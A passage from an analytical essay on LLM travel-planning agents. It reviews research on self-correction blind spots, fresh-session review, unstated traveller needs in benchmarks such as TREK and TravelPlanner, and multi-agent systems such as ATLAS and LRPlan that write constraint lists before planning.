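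Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one, meaning that they corrected errors in their own replies slightly more often than errors in other text. Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without extended reasoning, recovered from errors in its own reply 89.4% of the time with reasoning and 4.5% without it. There were exceptions, such as a small DeepSeek reasoning model with a 49% blind spot on the simplest questions. But if a loop already uses a strong reasoning model, a separate reader probably does much less to overcome the model's reluctance to correct itself than it would have in 2024.

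The blind-spot rate also doesn't estimate how many real errors a second reader would catch. Tsui took mistakes that small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models in a user's message, as if someone else had made them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes. This is a lower bound on how many errors the models had the knowledge to fix, and larger models might do better. The experiment included no correct answers, so it can't show whether a model that objects more readily to other people's errors also raises more false alarms.

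In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model flags a claim as wrong, an outcome that matters more to an advisor. They inserted a false step such as "5 × 16 = 96" into a model's reasoning and asked it to audit that reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated the false claim word for word as a user's message, a tool result or a block of stored notes.

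On ordering puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected a false claim that appeared only in its own reasoning, but it rejected the claim in 93% of cases when a user's message repeated it. In another test, repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning had little effect, so the improvement didn't come just from drawing attention to the claim. Strong reasoning models had less room to improve, and DeepSeek-R1 rejected the claim every time in every version of the test.

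The final answers changed little, because the models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the mistake. Silent correction may be enough for a model working alone, but it is useless in an advisor, since the refiner receives only what the advisor writes. This is probably the best argument for presenting a draft to the advisor as somebody else's work. Its practical value is harder to judge, because the researchers had already isolated the false claim, whereas an advisor reading a travel plan with thirty entries would first have to find the suspicious one.

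### Review in a fresh session

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested a fuller version of the idea, in which the reviewer has to search a whole piece of work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Song planted five errors in each, 150 in total, and compared four ways of reviewing them:

- in the session that produced the work, with the whole conversation visible
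- a second time in that session, with the first review visible
- in a fresh session with the work and the original request
- in a fresh session with only the work

The table gives average results. *Precision* is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and *recall* is the share of planted errors the reviewer found. *F1* combines the two, so a reviewer can't score well by reporting everything or almost nothing.

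| Review | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Fresh session, with the request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |

A review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session. It beat a single review in the original session by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The first version of Song's paper reported a larger advantage, but that advantage depended mostly on the first of three runs. The revised version also drops one same-session run because Song couldn't confirm that its records were unedited model output.

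The comparison may also undercount the fresh reviewers' correct findings. They wrote in English, while the other reviewers wrote in Korean, and the program that matched findings to the planted errors used Korean descriptions.

The results by type of error are more relevant to unstated rules. The fresh reviewer that saw only the work found 48% of factual errors and 37% of contradictions, but only 19% of omissions and 13% of errors about the setting in which somebody would use the work. To catch the last two kinds, a reader has to supply something the text leaves out. The review in the original session did about as well on omissions (20%) and slightly better on setting errors (18%). The standard review prompt included general reminders to check whether anything important was missing and whether the work would function in its intended environment, but these evidently weren't enough.

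*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether adding a second fresh reader finds more faults. It reused the same 30 pieces, with a matching program that handled Korean better and so gave higher scores. A single fresh review found 52.9% of the planted errors, and adding a second independent review raised this to 62.0%. But findings that matched no planted error rose from 5.2 to 9.7 per piece, and the F1 score fell from 37.6% to 26.3%.

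Song attributes the extra false alarms to pressure on later reviewers to report something new after the first has found the easy errors. That pressure can't explain the extra false alarms in the independent reviews, because the second reviewer received only the work, with no sign of an earlier review. A simpler explanation is that two lists of findings contain more false alarms than one. Some of the unmatched findings may also be real problems that Song hadn't planted.

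A refiner that acted only on problems both reviewers reported would avoid many of the false alarms. But it would also ignore any problem only one reviewer noticed, and a violation of an unstated rule is quite likely to be noticed by only one.

### What a separate advisor can add

To detect a broken unstated rule, an advisor has to consider the rule, with probability *k*, and then report the violation, with probability *s*. The detection rate is therefore *d* = *ks*. A fresh reader can raise *s* by removing any reluctance to criticise, but *d* cannot exceed *k*. A hint that states the rule raises *k*.

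Suppose an advisor considers a rule in 20% of the relevant plans and reports half of the violations it considers, so that *d* = 0.1. A separate reader that considered the rule equally often but reported every violation it considered would raise *d* to 0.2. Giving the original advisor the rule, so that it always considered it, would raise *d* to 0.5 even if it still reported only half of the violations. With the refiner and false-alarm rate from the earlier example (*r* = *b* = 0.5, *f* = 0.4), the break-even point is 20% for the original advisor, 33% for the separate reader and 56% for the advisor with the rule. These numbers are invented, and the separate reader would help more than the rule if the advisor nearly always thought of the rule but rarely reported violations.

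For the Nashville trip, a fresh advisor did not write the plan and does not see the reasoning behind it. This helps if the original model would have accepted the drive home only because it had already written it. But the advisor will still miss the error if it reads "drives her car home" without checking how the car got to Nashville.

Many loops already have most of what a fresh session offers. In the 2024 TravelPlanner experiment, GPT-4-Turbo judged plans written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and its feedback still produced almost no net gain in valid plans. Reluctance to fault its own output can't explain that result. Song's reviewers worked from the finished product alone, but a travel advisor also needs the request and the listings.

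Using a different model as advisor could raise *k* as well as *s*, if that model identifies rules that the planner misses. A larger advisor might do so more often, although the advisor's size mattered less than the refiner's on meeting schedules with stated rules. Two copies of the same model are less promising because they have the same knowledge and tend to attend to the same things, so the advisor will often miss the rules that the planner missed.

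## Travellers' unstated needs and the strongest models

A stronger model might think of more unstated rules without a hint or a second reader. Most experiments so far used models that are now old, so they can't settle this. The best recent evidence comes from *TREK*, a 2026 benchmark that scores unstated needs separately. It tests planning by a single agent, with no advisor or refiner. Its results therefore show which errors a revision loop would have to catch, but not whether it would catch them.

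### From a kind of traveller to a list of facilities

Of the benchmark's 800 tasks, 533 have a valid solution. In the other 267, the agent should refuse and give the right reason: something the traveller named doesn't exist, no direct flight serves the route, or the budget is too small. The researchers generated the flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars with code so that prices, times and places agree.

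Most requests mention one to three of 13 kinds of traveller, such as "with children", "elderly travelers" or "foodie". For each kind, the researchers drew up lists of suitable facilities in hotels, attractions and hire cars. The request names the kind of traveller but none of the facilities. The agent's instructions warn that the plan will be scored on these needs and tell the agent to work out the facilities itself. The search results show everything each hotel offers.

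The agent therefore knows that a hidden list exists and only has to guess its contents. The researchers acknowledge that it would be harder to infer the kind of traveller from an indirect remark, such as one about a grandmother who struggles with stairs.

A program scores each plan. For each kind of traveller, it checks each type of booking in each city. A check succeeds if the best item booked has at least one facility on the list. Checks for luxury travellers and foodies also test quality. The plan meets the unstated needs only if every check succeeds.

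Suppose the woman from Columbus takes her dog to Nashville. She asks for a three-day round trip "with pets", one room, a hire car and a total under $1,500. The agent finds direct flights, a well-rated hotel, a botanical garden and a car, all within budget. The accepted facilities in this invented trip come from the benchmark.

| Booking | Accepted facilities (any one is enough) | What the booked item offers | Result |
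|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Pet-friendly room, pet rest area, pet bed, durable flooring | Wi-Fi, air conditioning, luggage storage | Missed |
| Attraction | Pet-friendly area, pet water station, pet rest zone | Pet water station | Met |
| Hire car | Pet seat belt, pet-friendly car | Pet seat belt | Met |

The plan meets all her explicit requests and two of her three unstated needs, but it fails because the hotel doesn't cater for the dog. The researchers use a missing pet-friendly hotel as their example of this kind of failure. The agent could have avoided the mistake by filtering the hotel search for pet-friendly rooms.

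### What the fifteen agents got wrong

The agent built on GPT-5.6 solved 46.2% of the solvable tasks, the next best solved 17.1%, and the median agent solved 6.6%. The table shows how often five of the 15 agents failed on selected dimensions, as a percentage of the tasks to which each dimension applies.

| Agent | Solvable tasks solved | Requested item missing | Invented item | Unstated need missed | Over budget | Impossible travel times |
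|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 46.2 | 12.8 | 5.1 | 53.7 | 5.3 | 13.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17.1 | 19.3 | 7.1 | 73.1 | 8.3 | 50.7 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking (median) | 6.6 | 42.6 | 13.1 | 74.9 | 16.3 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.9 | 15.0 | 5.4 | 77.3 | 8.6 | 85.4 |
| Nova-Pro | 0.0 | 78.2 | 27.8 | 89.6 | 27.0 | 89.5 |

GPT-5.6 met travellers' unstated needs on 46.3% of the tasks that had them, and it passed every other dimension at least 86.7% of the time. Better models have reduced the problem but not removed it. Nova-Pro failed on travel times 89.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 13.3%, but their failure rates on unstated needs were much closer, at 89.6% and 53.7%.

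One likely reason is that the agents could look up the travel-time rule. A free tool returned the exact minimum time the scoring program required between two places, while no tool listed the facilities for each kind of traveller. But access to a rule wasn't always enough, as Qwen3-Next-80B used the tool on 95.6% of tasks and still got travel times wrong on 93.8%.

The all-or-nothing scoring understates how often GPT-5.6 passed individual checks. A trip to two cities by two kinds of traveller involves eight checks on hotels and attractions alone. If the checks were independent, an agent that passed each one 91% of the time would pass all eight only 47% of the time. But the scoring can't fully explain the result, because GPT-5.6 followed the rule against invented items on 94.9% of tasks, and that rule also covers every booking in the plan.

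An agent may recognise a traveller's unstated need and still book a hotel that doesn't meet it. Half of the solvable tasks have a budget only 2% to 10% above the cheapest valid plan, so an agent may know that a dog needs a pet-friendly room but book a cheaper hotel because it can't fit the right one into the budget. GPT-4o had a similar weakness in an earlier test. It could list nearly every stated requirement but overlooked most of the suitable accommodation.

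A hotel with nothing for a dog should be one of the easier faults for an advisor to find, because the advisor only has to compare the kind of traveller with one hotel's list of amenities. To catch a minimum-stay error, it has to check the number of nights, and to catch a missing car, it has to look at an earlier day. Once the advisor reports that a hotel has nothing for the dog, the refiner has to find another hotel that the traveller can afford.

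By the break-even formula, a loop would raise GPT-5.6's score if it repaired faulty plans at more than 0.86 times the rate at which it spoiled valid ones. For the median agent, the ratio would only have to exceed 0.07, but even that is harder to reach when a plan has several faults to repair, as that agent's plans often do.

### Evidence on other models

No scores on this benchmark seem to be available for models newer than GPT-5.6, which is no longer OpenAI's strongest model. The researchers couldn't use Anthropic's Claude models from their location, and they didn't test Google's Gemini models. They suggest reading 46.2% as a lower bound on what the best models could achieve.

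In *DeepPlanning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Claude and Gemini that predate GPT-5.6. Their 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, require a schedule timed to the minute. A program checks each plan against the traveller's stated requirements and, separately, against eight areas of common sense, including opening hours, visit lengths and correct costs. The best model, GPT-5.2, met every stated requirement in 83.3% of its plans, but only 35.0% were correct in every respect.

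These two figures limit how many plans could have passed every commonsense check. A plan that passed them all but wasn't fully correct must have broken a stated requirement, and only 16.7% of GPT-5.2's plans did that. So at most 51.7% of its plans passed every commonsense check. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the limit is 51.8%, compared with 70.9% for the stated requirements. Some of this difference may come from the number of commonsense checks, since the eight areas contain 21 of them.

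Zhang and colleagues also report that agents detected constraints in the request more easily than those hidden in the environment, such as an attraction that is closed on the planned day or a flight with too few seats. An agent can find these with its tools instead of guessing, but it has to think to check.

Longer reasoning raised the share of fully correct plans GPT-5.2 produced on these tasks from 0.4% to 35.0%. In *TREK*, Kimi-K2-Thinking solved fewer tasks than Kimi-K2.5, but those are different versions of Kimi, so the GPT-5.2 comparison is better evidence of whether longer reasoning helps.

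### Common sense or a benchmark's conventions

In all these scores, a missed need counts as an error. One could object that some "commonsense" rules are only conventions chosen for the benchmark, which no reader could infer with certainty. An advisor that let a violation of such a rule pass would not have overlooked anything a sensible traveller cares about.

Benchmarks disagree about such rules. *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes the budget check as common sense and allows a plan to cost up to 1.5 times the limit. A $2,500 trip on a $2,000 budget would pass that check but fail in TravelPlanner and *TREK*.

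A careful reader of the request could infer some of the facilities listed for each kind of traveller, but not others. The last column of the next table is a judgement about which ones could be inferred.

| Traveller | Booking | Accepted facilities | Could a reader infer them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | Hotel | Accessible entrance, ramp or lift, adapted room or bathroom, Braille signage | Yes |
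| With children | Hire car | Child seat, child locks | Yes |
| Photography | Hotel | Scenic room, sunrise call, photography package | The scenic room, probably |
| Elderly | Hire car | Advanced driving assistance | Unlikely |
| Photography | Hire car | Remote shooting support | No |

Longer lists are more forgiving because any one facility is enough, so an agent that thinks of a scenic room doesn't also need to think of a sunrise call. If the list has only one entry, the agent must find that one. Accepting any one facility can also let a bad plan through, since a hotel with Braille signage but steps at the door would satisfy the check for a disabled traveller who uses a wheelchair. An advisor with good judgement could therefore disagree with the scoring program in either direction.

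The researchers cite surveys to show that each kind of traveller exists and has roughly the concerns they describe. They concede that the surveys don't establish which facilities each kind needs, and call their lists of facilities "our operationalisation". They chose facilities that a program could check in the records.

The researchers' own revisions show that such intuitions can be unreliable. In an earlier version, they listed 19 pairs of traveller types as incompatible, including elderly travellers with nightlife and business travellers with pets. When they checked 105,335 records, they found thousands of places that suited both members of each pair, much as they did for the pairs they had allowed. They dropped the list, partly because some entries were stereotypes about age, disability or gender.

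The published failure rates aren't broken down by kind of traveller, so we can't tell how many of GPT-5.6's misses involved ramps and how many involved sunrise calls. The split could make a large difference, because if the program ignored unstated needs altogether, GPT-5.6's score might rise from 46.2% to as much as 86%, the share of its plans that a traveller could physically carry out.

TravelPlanner's ban on repeated restaurants is more clearly a convention. Xie and colleagues justify their commonsense rules with the example that visiting the same attraction repeatedly "is not typical". But unusual behaviour isn't necessarily a mistake. Returning to a café isn't unusual on a week's trip with around 20 meals, and the benchmark's own sample plan includes a repeat visit.

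However, the ban had little effect on the original scores. GPT-4-Turbo broke it in only about 10% of its test-set plans when it had the listings. Without the ban, the share of plans that met all the commonsense constraints could have risen from 15.2% to at most 26%, and probably much less, since many of the plans that broke the ban would have broken another rule too. The model most often broke the minimum-stay rule, which isn't a matter of taste, because a host with a three-night minimum can turn away a guest who wants two nights.

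### The reply from the reference plans

*TREK* partly answers the objection. Every solvable task comes with a reference plan that gets full marks from the scoring program. Ten researchers with or working towards a doctorate and five people from the travel industry rated these plans for realism and for whether a traveller could follow them. The average was 4.25 out of 5, and plans that received low scores or divided the raters were revised.

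This is good evidence that the rules don't demand anything impossible or absurd, but much weaker evidence that anyone could infer them from the request. The raters judged finished plans and didn't have to work out the needs themselves. A rater could find a plan realistic when a photographer's hotel offers sunrise calls without thinking the calls were necessary. The same raters also checked whether the plans fit the kinds of traveller, so they may have known the facility lists.

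The raters also did not assess the agents' plans. If raters scored plans that failed on unstated needs about as high as the reference plans, many of the failures would be breaches of convention that travellers wouldn't mind. The researchers leave this comparison to future work.

The full marks also depend partly on how the researchers set the rules. A visit must last for the attraction's minimum duration or 60 minutes, whichever is shorter, because requiring the full minimum would have failed 26% of the timed visits in the reference plans. This adjustment was reasonable, but it means the reference plans helped shape the rules they are supposed to support.

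The reference plans for TravelPlanner have a similar limitation. The graduate students who wrote them had to satisfy the scoring script, so the plans don't show that the students would have followed the same rules unprompted. A better test would be to give people only the requests and ask what they would insist on. A facility that nearly everyone named would count as common sense, and one that hardly anyone named as a convention.

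On present evidence, the objection holds for remote shooting support and the restaurant ban, but not for needs such as a step-free entrance or a room that accepts a dog. Many needs fall in between, and for those it would be sensible to ask the traveller, but the instructions in *TREK* forbid asking.

*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (November 2026) tests travel-planning agents with a simulated user who has hidden preferences. The agent can ask the user questions, or show one or two itineraries and ask for feedback. The user answers only the question asked and volunteers no other preferences, so the agent has to think of pets, for example, before it can ask about them. Showing an itinerary requires less foresight, because the user can name an aspect of the plan that the agent hadn't considered.

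## Agents that write down the unstated rules first

An agent that can't ask the traveller what she needs can still try to work out the unstated rules before it plans. If it writes them down, the planner can follow the list and the advisor can check the plan against it, as it would with stated rules. This should raise *k*, the chance that the advisor considers a rule at all. Two systems from 2025 work this way. ATLAS writes a new list for every request, based on the request and on what its searches find. LRPlan writes one list for all requests, based on earlier attempts that passed or failed.

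### ATLAS on one request

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, divide travel planning among five agents.

1. The *search agent* looks up transport, rooms, restaurants and attractions.
2. The *constraint manager* reads the request and the search results and writes a numbered list of rules for this trip.
3. The *planner* writes a plan that should follow the list. It also makes the revisions, so it is the refiner too.
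4. The *checker* is the advisor. It compares the plan with the list and calls it valid, invalid or unsatisfiable, which means that no plan could succeed with the information found so far. An invalid plan goes back to the planner with the reasons, and the checker reviews at most three plans per search.
5. The *search advisor* steps in when this loop ends without a valid plan. It works out what information is missing and tells the search agent what to look up, and the constraint manager then rewrites the list. This can happen up to ten times.

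In one published run, five people wanted to travel from Charlotte to Hilton Head for three days on a $7,000 budget and eat Italian and French food. The first search found the drive to Hilton Head, but no drive back and no flights. The constraint manager wrote seven rules. Four repeated the request, and the other three required a room with a minimum stay of at most two nights, a trip that ended in Charlotte, and that the group drive.

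| Plan | Transport | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive there and back | Unsatisfiable: no information about the drive back |
| 2 (after a search for flights) | Drive there and back | Invalid: no information about the drive back |
| 3 | Drive there, fly back | Invalid: the car would stay behind in Hilton Head |
| 4 | Fly there and back | Valid |

The objection to plan 3 is the reverse of the Nashville error. The checker found it without a rule about what happens to a car, since by then the list only required the group to drive or take one of the flights. So an advisor can catch this kind of fault from its own knowledge of travel.

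But the fault arose only because the checker raised a false alarm. Plans 1 and 2 were reasonable, since travelers who can drive to Hilton Head can also drive back. The checker probably applied too literally its instructions, which stress that every detail must come from the supplied information. The search advisor then asked for flights in both directions, although looking up the drive back would have been enough. The approved flights cost $141 a person, while the listings priced the outbound drive at $19.

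The checker raised the same objection in another of the three published TravelPlanner runs, a trip from Pittsburgh to Baltimore. It called the plan unsatisfiable for lacking information about the way home, even though the constraint manager had already listed the cost of the return drive, $40 for both directions.

### What each agent adds

Choi and colleagues tested ATLAS on TravelPlanner in the mode where agents must search for the listings themselves. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role, ATLAS solved 44.4% of the 180 validation requests. The best alternative, PMC, in which a manager agent splits the task into parts for other agents, solved 23.3%. On the 1,000 test requests, ATLAS solved 35.0% and the best alternative, Reflexion, solved 22.7%. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper has the same validation figures, but a summary on Google's research site, credited to Jha and Choi (2025),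 gives 17.8% for the best alternative, which matches the score of a simpler baseline in the paper.

The researchers also ran reduced versions on the validation requests.

| Version | All commonsense constraints met (%) | All hard constraints met (%) | Final pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, then a plan, no checks | 26.1 | 38.9 | 17.8 |
| Up to one check | 42.2 | 53.3 | 29.4 |
| Up to three checks | 40.0 | 61.7 | 31.1 |
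| Up to five checks | 40.0 | 58.9 | 32.2 |
| Three checks per search, one extra search | 45.6 | 71.7 | 40.6 |
| Three checks per search, five extra searches | 47.8 | 76.7 | 44.4 |
| Full system | 48.3 | 74.4 | 44.4 |
| Full system without the constraint manager | 41.7 | 60.0 | 30.0 |

A single check by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the number of plans that met every commonsense constraint from 47 to 76. In the 2024 experiment with a language model as advisor, the first round raised that number from 58 to 59. The larger gain may be partly due to the model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is much stronger than those of 2024. Some of it may also come from the list of rules rather than the check, because the baseline is plain ReAct, which has no constraint manager.

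Further checks did not improve results on the commonsense constraints, and going from three checks to five solved only two more requests. One extra search solved 17 more. An extra search also provides a new list and up to three new plans, so the additional attempts could explain part of the benefit, but extra attempts without new information helped very little. Choi and colleagues conclude that by this point the plans were failing because the agent lacked information, such as a listing for a room that allows children in a city it hadn't yet considered.

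Removing the constraint manager lowered the number of solved requests from 80 to 54. Plans that met all the hard constraints fell by 26, and those that met all the commonsense constraints fell by 12. So the agent meant to uncover unstated rules seems to help more with the stated ones. This resembles the earlier test in which models chose suitable rooms much more reliably when labels repeated requirements already in the request. A written list reminds the planner of a requirement while it works on something else.

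### The two rules missing from the list

ATLAS reduced violations of the minimum-stay rule from 33 to 4. Its constraint manager turned the minimum number of nights listed in the search results into a rule.

Plans still commonly combined flights with driving or repeated a restaurant. Neither a request nor a hotel listing contains the rules against these errors. The constraint manager's instructions also exclude any rule it can't derive from the request and the search results, and none of the lists in the three published TravelPlanner runs forbids repeating a restaurant.

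The researchers wrote some of the other rules into ATLAS's prompts. Under its prompt, the constraint manager must assume that every trip returns to its starting point, even if the request doesn't mention this. The checker's prompt requires plans to include every necessary meal and room, bans details from outside the supplied information, and includes a minimum-stay violation in its sample feedback. These prompts cover about half of TravelPlanner's commonsense rules, although Choi and colleagues describe ATLAS as working without prior knowledge of the constraints. The two persistent errors break rules that aren't in the prompts.

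When the researchers gave the constraint manager those two rules, the final pass rate rose from 44.4% to 59.4%, a gain of 27 requests. Adding the constraint manager had produced almost exactly the same gain. The number of plans that met every commonsense constraint rose from 87 to 127. The two errors largely disappeared, and most of the remaining ones were illogical routes and invented details. So with a capable model, an agent can follow these rules once they are on the list, and the difficulty is getting them onto it.

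Choi and colleagues object that both rules are specific to the benchmark, and one of their runs supports this. A traveller from Kona, Hawaii, wanted to visit three cities in California, and ATLAS had her fly to Los Angeles, drive to San Francisco and San Diego, and fly home. This is an ordinary trip with a hire car, but the benchmark counts it as a transport conflict. ATLAS solved 55% of hard requests but only 43% of easy ones, perhaps because hard requests often rule out flying or driving.

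The constraint manager can also invent rules. In the Kona run, it wrote that the traveler must drive between the Californian cities, although the request didn't mention driving. In the Hilton Head run, it turned the group's liking for Italian and French food into a requirement that meals come from restaurants serving one or the other. The checker may wrongly reject a plan for breaking an invented rule. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

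The Kona run comes from a separate test with live web searches. ATLAS's first plans passed 26.1% of the time, compared with 21.1% for ReAct. After two rounds of corrective feedback on the violations in their plans, ATLAS solved 83.9% of the requests, the highest score in the paper, and ReAct solved 58.9%. This is good evidence that ATLAS can act on accurate criticism, which is guided refinement, but weak evidence that it can find the faults itself.

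### Running time and the underlying model

In *HiMAP-Travel*, Bui, Li and Liu (2026) criticise ATLAS for taking six minutes to plan a three-day trip, relying heavily on the quality of the underlying model, and offering no way to train it. Most of the criticism is fair, although they were presenting a competing system.

The ATLAS paper gives the six-minute figure in its text, while its detailed results show a median of 4.1 minutes for three-day trips and about 8 minutes for longer ones. ReAct took between 1.4 and 3.8 minutes. The slowest runs are a bigger problem, since a quarter of the five-day plans took more than 26 minutes. A traveller planning a holiday might accept that wait, but probably not if they had to sit at a screen the whole time.

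The gain from using ATLAS instead of ReAct was about half as large with Claude Sonnet 4 as with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Claude, ATLAS solved 23.3% of the validation requests and ReAct solved 11.7%. With either method, 38.9% of plans met all the hard constraints. Supplying the two missing rules raised the final pass rate to 33.3%, a smaller improvement than with Gemini.

The complaint about training is weaker. ATLAS uses its models without further training, but the records of such a system can be used to train another model, as in *IMAGINE*.

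Bui and colleagues report that their system, built on a small model trained with reinforcement learning, solved 52.7% of the test requests. That is almost 18 percentage points more than ATLAS, but their agents have less to infer. *HiMAP-Travel* uses a shared record to enforce the budget, prevent duplicates and keep to one mode of transport, which covers both rules that ATLAS missed.

### LRPlan and its ten training requests

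*LRPLAN* (Karthikeyan, Dehlan and colleagues, 2025) combines an ordinary language model with a reasoning model. The goal is a system that can learn the rules of a new kind of task without a person writing prompts for it.

Before handling any new requests, LRPlan goes through a short learning phase.

1. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 attempts ten of TravelPlanner's training requests and records its reasoning.
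2. A validator marks each plan "pass" or "fail", without giving a reason.
3. A language model, the *pattern recogniser*, compares up to five successes and five failures and notes what tends to work.
4. The *rule extractor* turns these patterns into rules.
5. The *self-corrector* studies the places where DeepSeek-R1 changed its mind and notes common mistakes and ways to fix them.

A new request then needs only two calls. A language model drafts a plan using the patterns and rules, and a reasoning model acts as both advisor and refiner, reviewing and rewriting the plan using the notes on mistakes.

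The next table compares LRPlan with single models that received the same listings but no lessons. It gives the percentage of the 180 validation plans that met each requirement.

| System | No repeated restaurant | Minimum stay | No transport conflict | Budget | All commonsense | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 60 | 73 | 30 | 29.4 | 3.9 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 49 | 49 | 73 | 42 | 17.2 | 8.3 |
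| DeepSeek-V3 | 80 | 36 | 72 | 32 | 19.4 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 57 | 39 | 70 | 53 | 16.1 | 11.1 |
| LRPlan, GPT-4o and o3-mini | 87 | 66 | 74 | 51 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| LRPlan, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 83 | 45 | 74 | 74 | 30.0 | 21.7 |

LRPlan clearly beat single models and the other multi-agent systems in the study, the best of which solved 12.8%. The GPT-4o version of LRPlan cost $12.41 to run, compared with $33.02 for that system.

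The lessons seem to be mostly about money. With the DeepSeek models, the share of plans within budget rose from 32% for the language model alone to 74%, while the share without a transport conflict barely changed. The rules from this version, which Karthikeyan and colleagues publish in full, explain why. One caps each meal at 15% of the remaining daily budget, another allows a flight only if it costs no more than 40% of the total, and a third selects the cheapest suitable room. None forbids combining a flight with driving or returning to a restaurant. The researchers give a ban on mixing driving with other transport as an example of what the method might learn, but the published list doesn't contain one.

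The validator's verdicts made such rules hard to discover. A plan that fails only because it repeats a restaurant gets the same "fail" as one that costs twice the budget, so the pattern recogniser has to guess the reason. The published patterns refer to just two attempts, one that passed and one that failed. They list overlooked flights, expensive restaurants and incomplete sums as reasons for the failure. These guesses are reasonable, but the verdict doesn't confirm them.

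### Why reasoning models did worse on common sense

Karthikeyan and colleagues found that reasoning models followed the stated rules better than non-reasoning models but the unstated ones worse. Without lessons, o3-mini met all the hard constraints in 41.1% of its plans and GPT-4o in 22.2%, while GPT-4o did better on the commonsense constraints. The DeepSeek models followed the same pattern, although they differed by only six plans on the commonsense constraints. The researchers suggest that training for step-by-step logic may reduce the flexibility a model needs for softer expectations, but they leave the cause to future work.

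The rates for individual rules suggest a narrower explanation, that the reasoning models fell behind mainly on avoiding repeated restaurants. GPT-4o avoided them in 95% of its plans and o3-mini in 49%, and DeepSeek-R1 was 23 points behind DeepSeek-V3. On the other commonsense rules with published rates, the models in each pair were at most 11 points apart, and the reasoning models sometimes did better, as o3-mini did on sensible city routes.

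So the finding is largely about one rule, and that rule is more a convention than common sense. A planner that is trying to stay within budget has a good reason to return to the cheapest suitable restaurant, and nobody told these models not to. This is a guess about their reasoning, but it fits the fact that both reasoning models kept to the budget more often. It would also help explain why ATLAS, which used another reasoning model, repeated restaurants so often when GPT-4-Turbo rarely did in 2024. The finding is therefore poor evidence that a reasoning model would overlook a car left in another city. All four models combined flights and driving about equally often.

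### What LRPlan's refiner repaired and broke

The researchers also ran LRPlan without the refiner, and with the planner's own model in that role.

| Planner | Refiner | All commonsense (%) | All hard (%) | Final pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 45.6 | 36.7 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 43.9 | 35.6 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o | o3-mini | 37.2 | 45.6 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 30.6 | 57.8 | 16.7 |
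| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 31.1 | 57.8 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0 | 60.6 | 21.7 |

When o3-mini revised GPT-4o's drafts, 16 more plans met the hard constraints and 15 fewer met the commonsense ones. The number that met both rose by only four. The revisions fixed violations of stated rules but introduced violations of unstated ones, as Reflexion did in the original TravelPlanner experiments, probably because o3-mini made the plans cheaper by repeating restaurants. DeepSeek-R1's revisions broke fewer commonsense constraints and raised the number of plans that met both kinds by nine.

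A language model solved no more requests when it refined its own draft than when it did not. In one worked example of LRPlan, the refiner added "Quick meal at the airport" as lunch before an 11:36 flight. No such restaurant appears in the draft or its rules, so TravelPlanner's scoring script would probably treat it as invented.

It is hard to tell which lessons mattered. Before any refinement, GPT-4o solved seven requests without lessons and 28 with the patterns and rules. But removing the rule extractor from the full system led it to solve just three fewer requests with the OpenAI models and one fewer with DeepSeek. Removing the pattern recogniser made no difference with the OpenAI models and led to five fewer with DeepSeek, while removing the self-corrector led to one fewer with the OpenAI models and six fewer with DeepSeek. Some of these differences could be chance. The rules are also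 rewritten from the patterns, so a planner that loses one still gets most of the same content from the other.

Karthikeyan and colleagues repeated the test on 63 scheduling tasks in kitchens, households and laboratories, where the prompt lists every action and how long it takes. Adding o3-mini as refiner to GPT-4o's drafts raised the share of fully completed tasks from 41.3% to 74.6%. But o3-mini also reached 74.6% when it filled both roles, so the gain probably came more from its skill at scheduling than from pairing two different models. With the DeepSeek models, the refiner lowered the share slightly.

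### What each system can know in advance

The scores of ATLAS and LRPlan aren't comparable, because ATLAS had to search for its listings and used a stronger model. Comparing where each looks for its rules is more useful.

| | ATLAS | LRPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Available before the first request | Hand-written prompts that contain some of the rules | Verdicts on ten attempts at training requests |
| When it writes the rules | For each request, after searching | Once, for all later requests |
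| Where it finds them | The request, the search results and the model's own knowledge | Differences between attempts that passed and failed |
| A rule it is likely to find | This room requires three nights | Keep a running total of the costs |
| A rule it is likely to miss | One that appears in no request or listing | One whose violation the verdicts don't explain |

ATLAS can respond to a rule it has never seen before, such as an unusual house rule, as long as the rule appears in the text. LRPlan could in principle learn a convention that appears nowhere in the text, because a plan that breaks it fails. But LRPlan has only ten verdicts to learn from. DeepSeek-R1 solved 11.1% of the validation requests without help, and at that rate only about one of the ten training attempts would succeed, which leaves little to compare with the failures.

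Those verdicts also need a source. TravelPlanner has a validator that can supply them, and Karthikeyan and colleagues suggest that a human expert could judge ten plans in minutes. That expert could just as easily write down why each plan failed, which would be far more informative than "fail".

### When the lessons concern the wrong error

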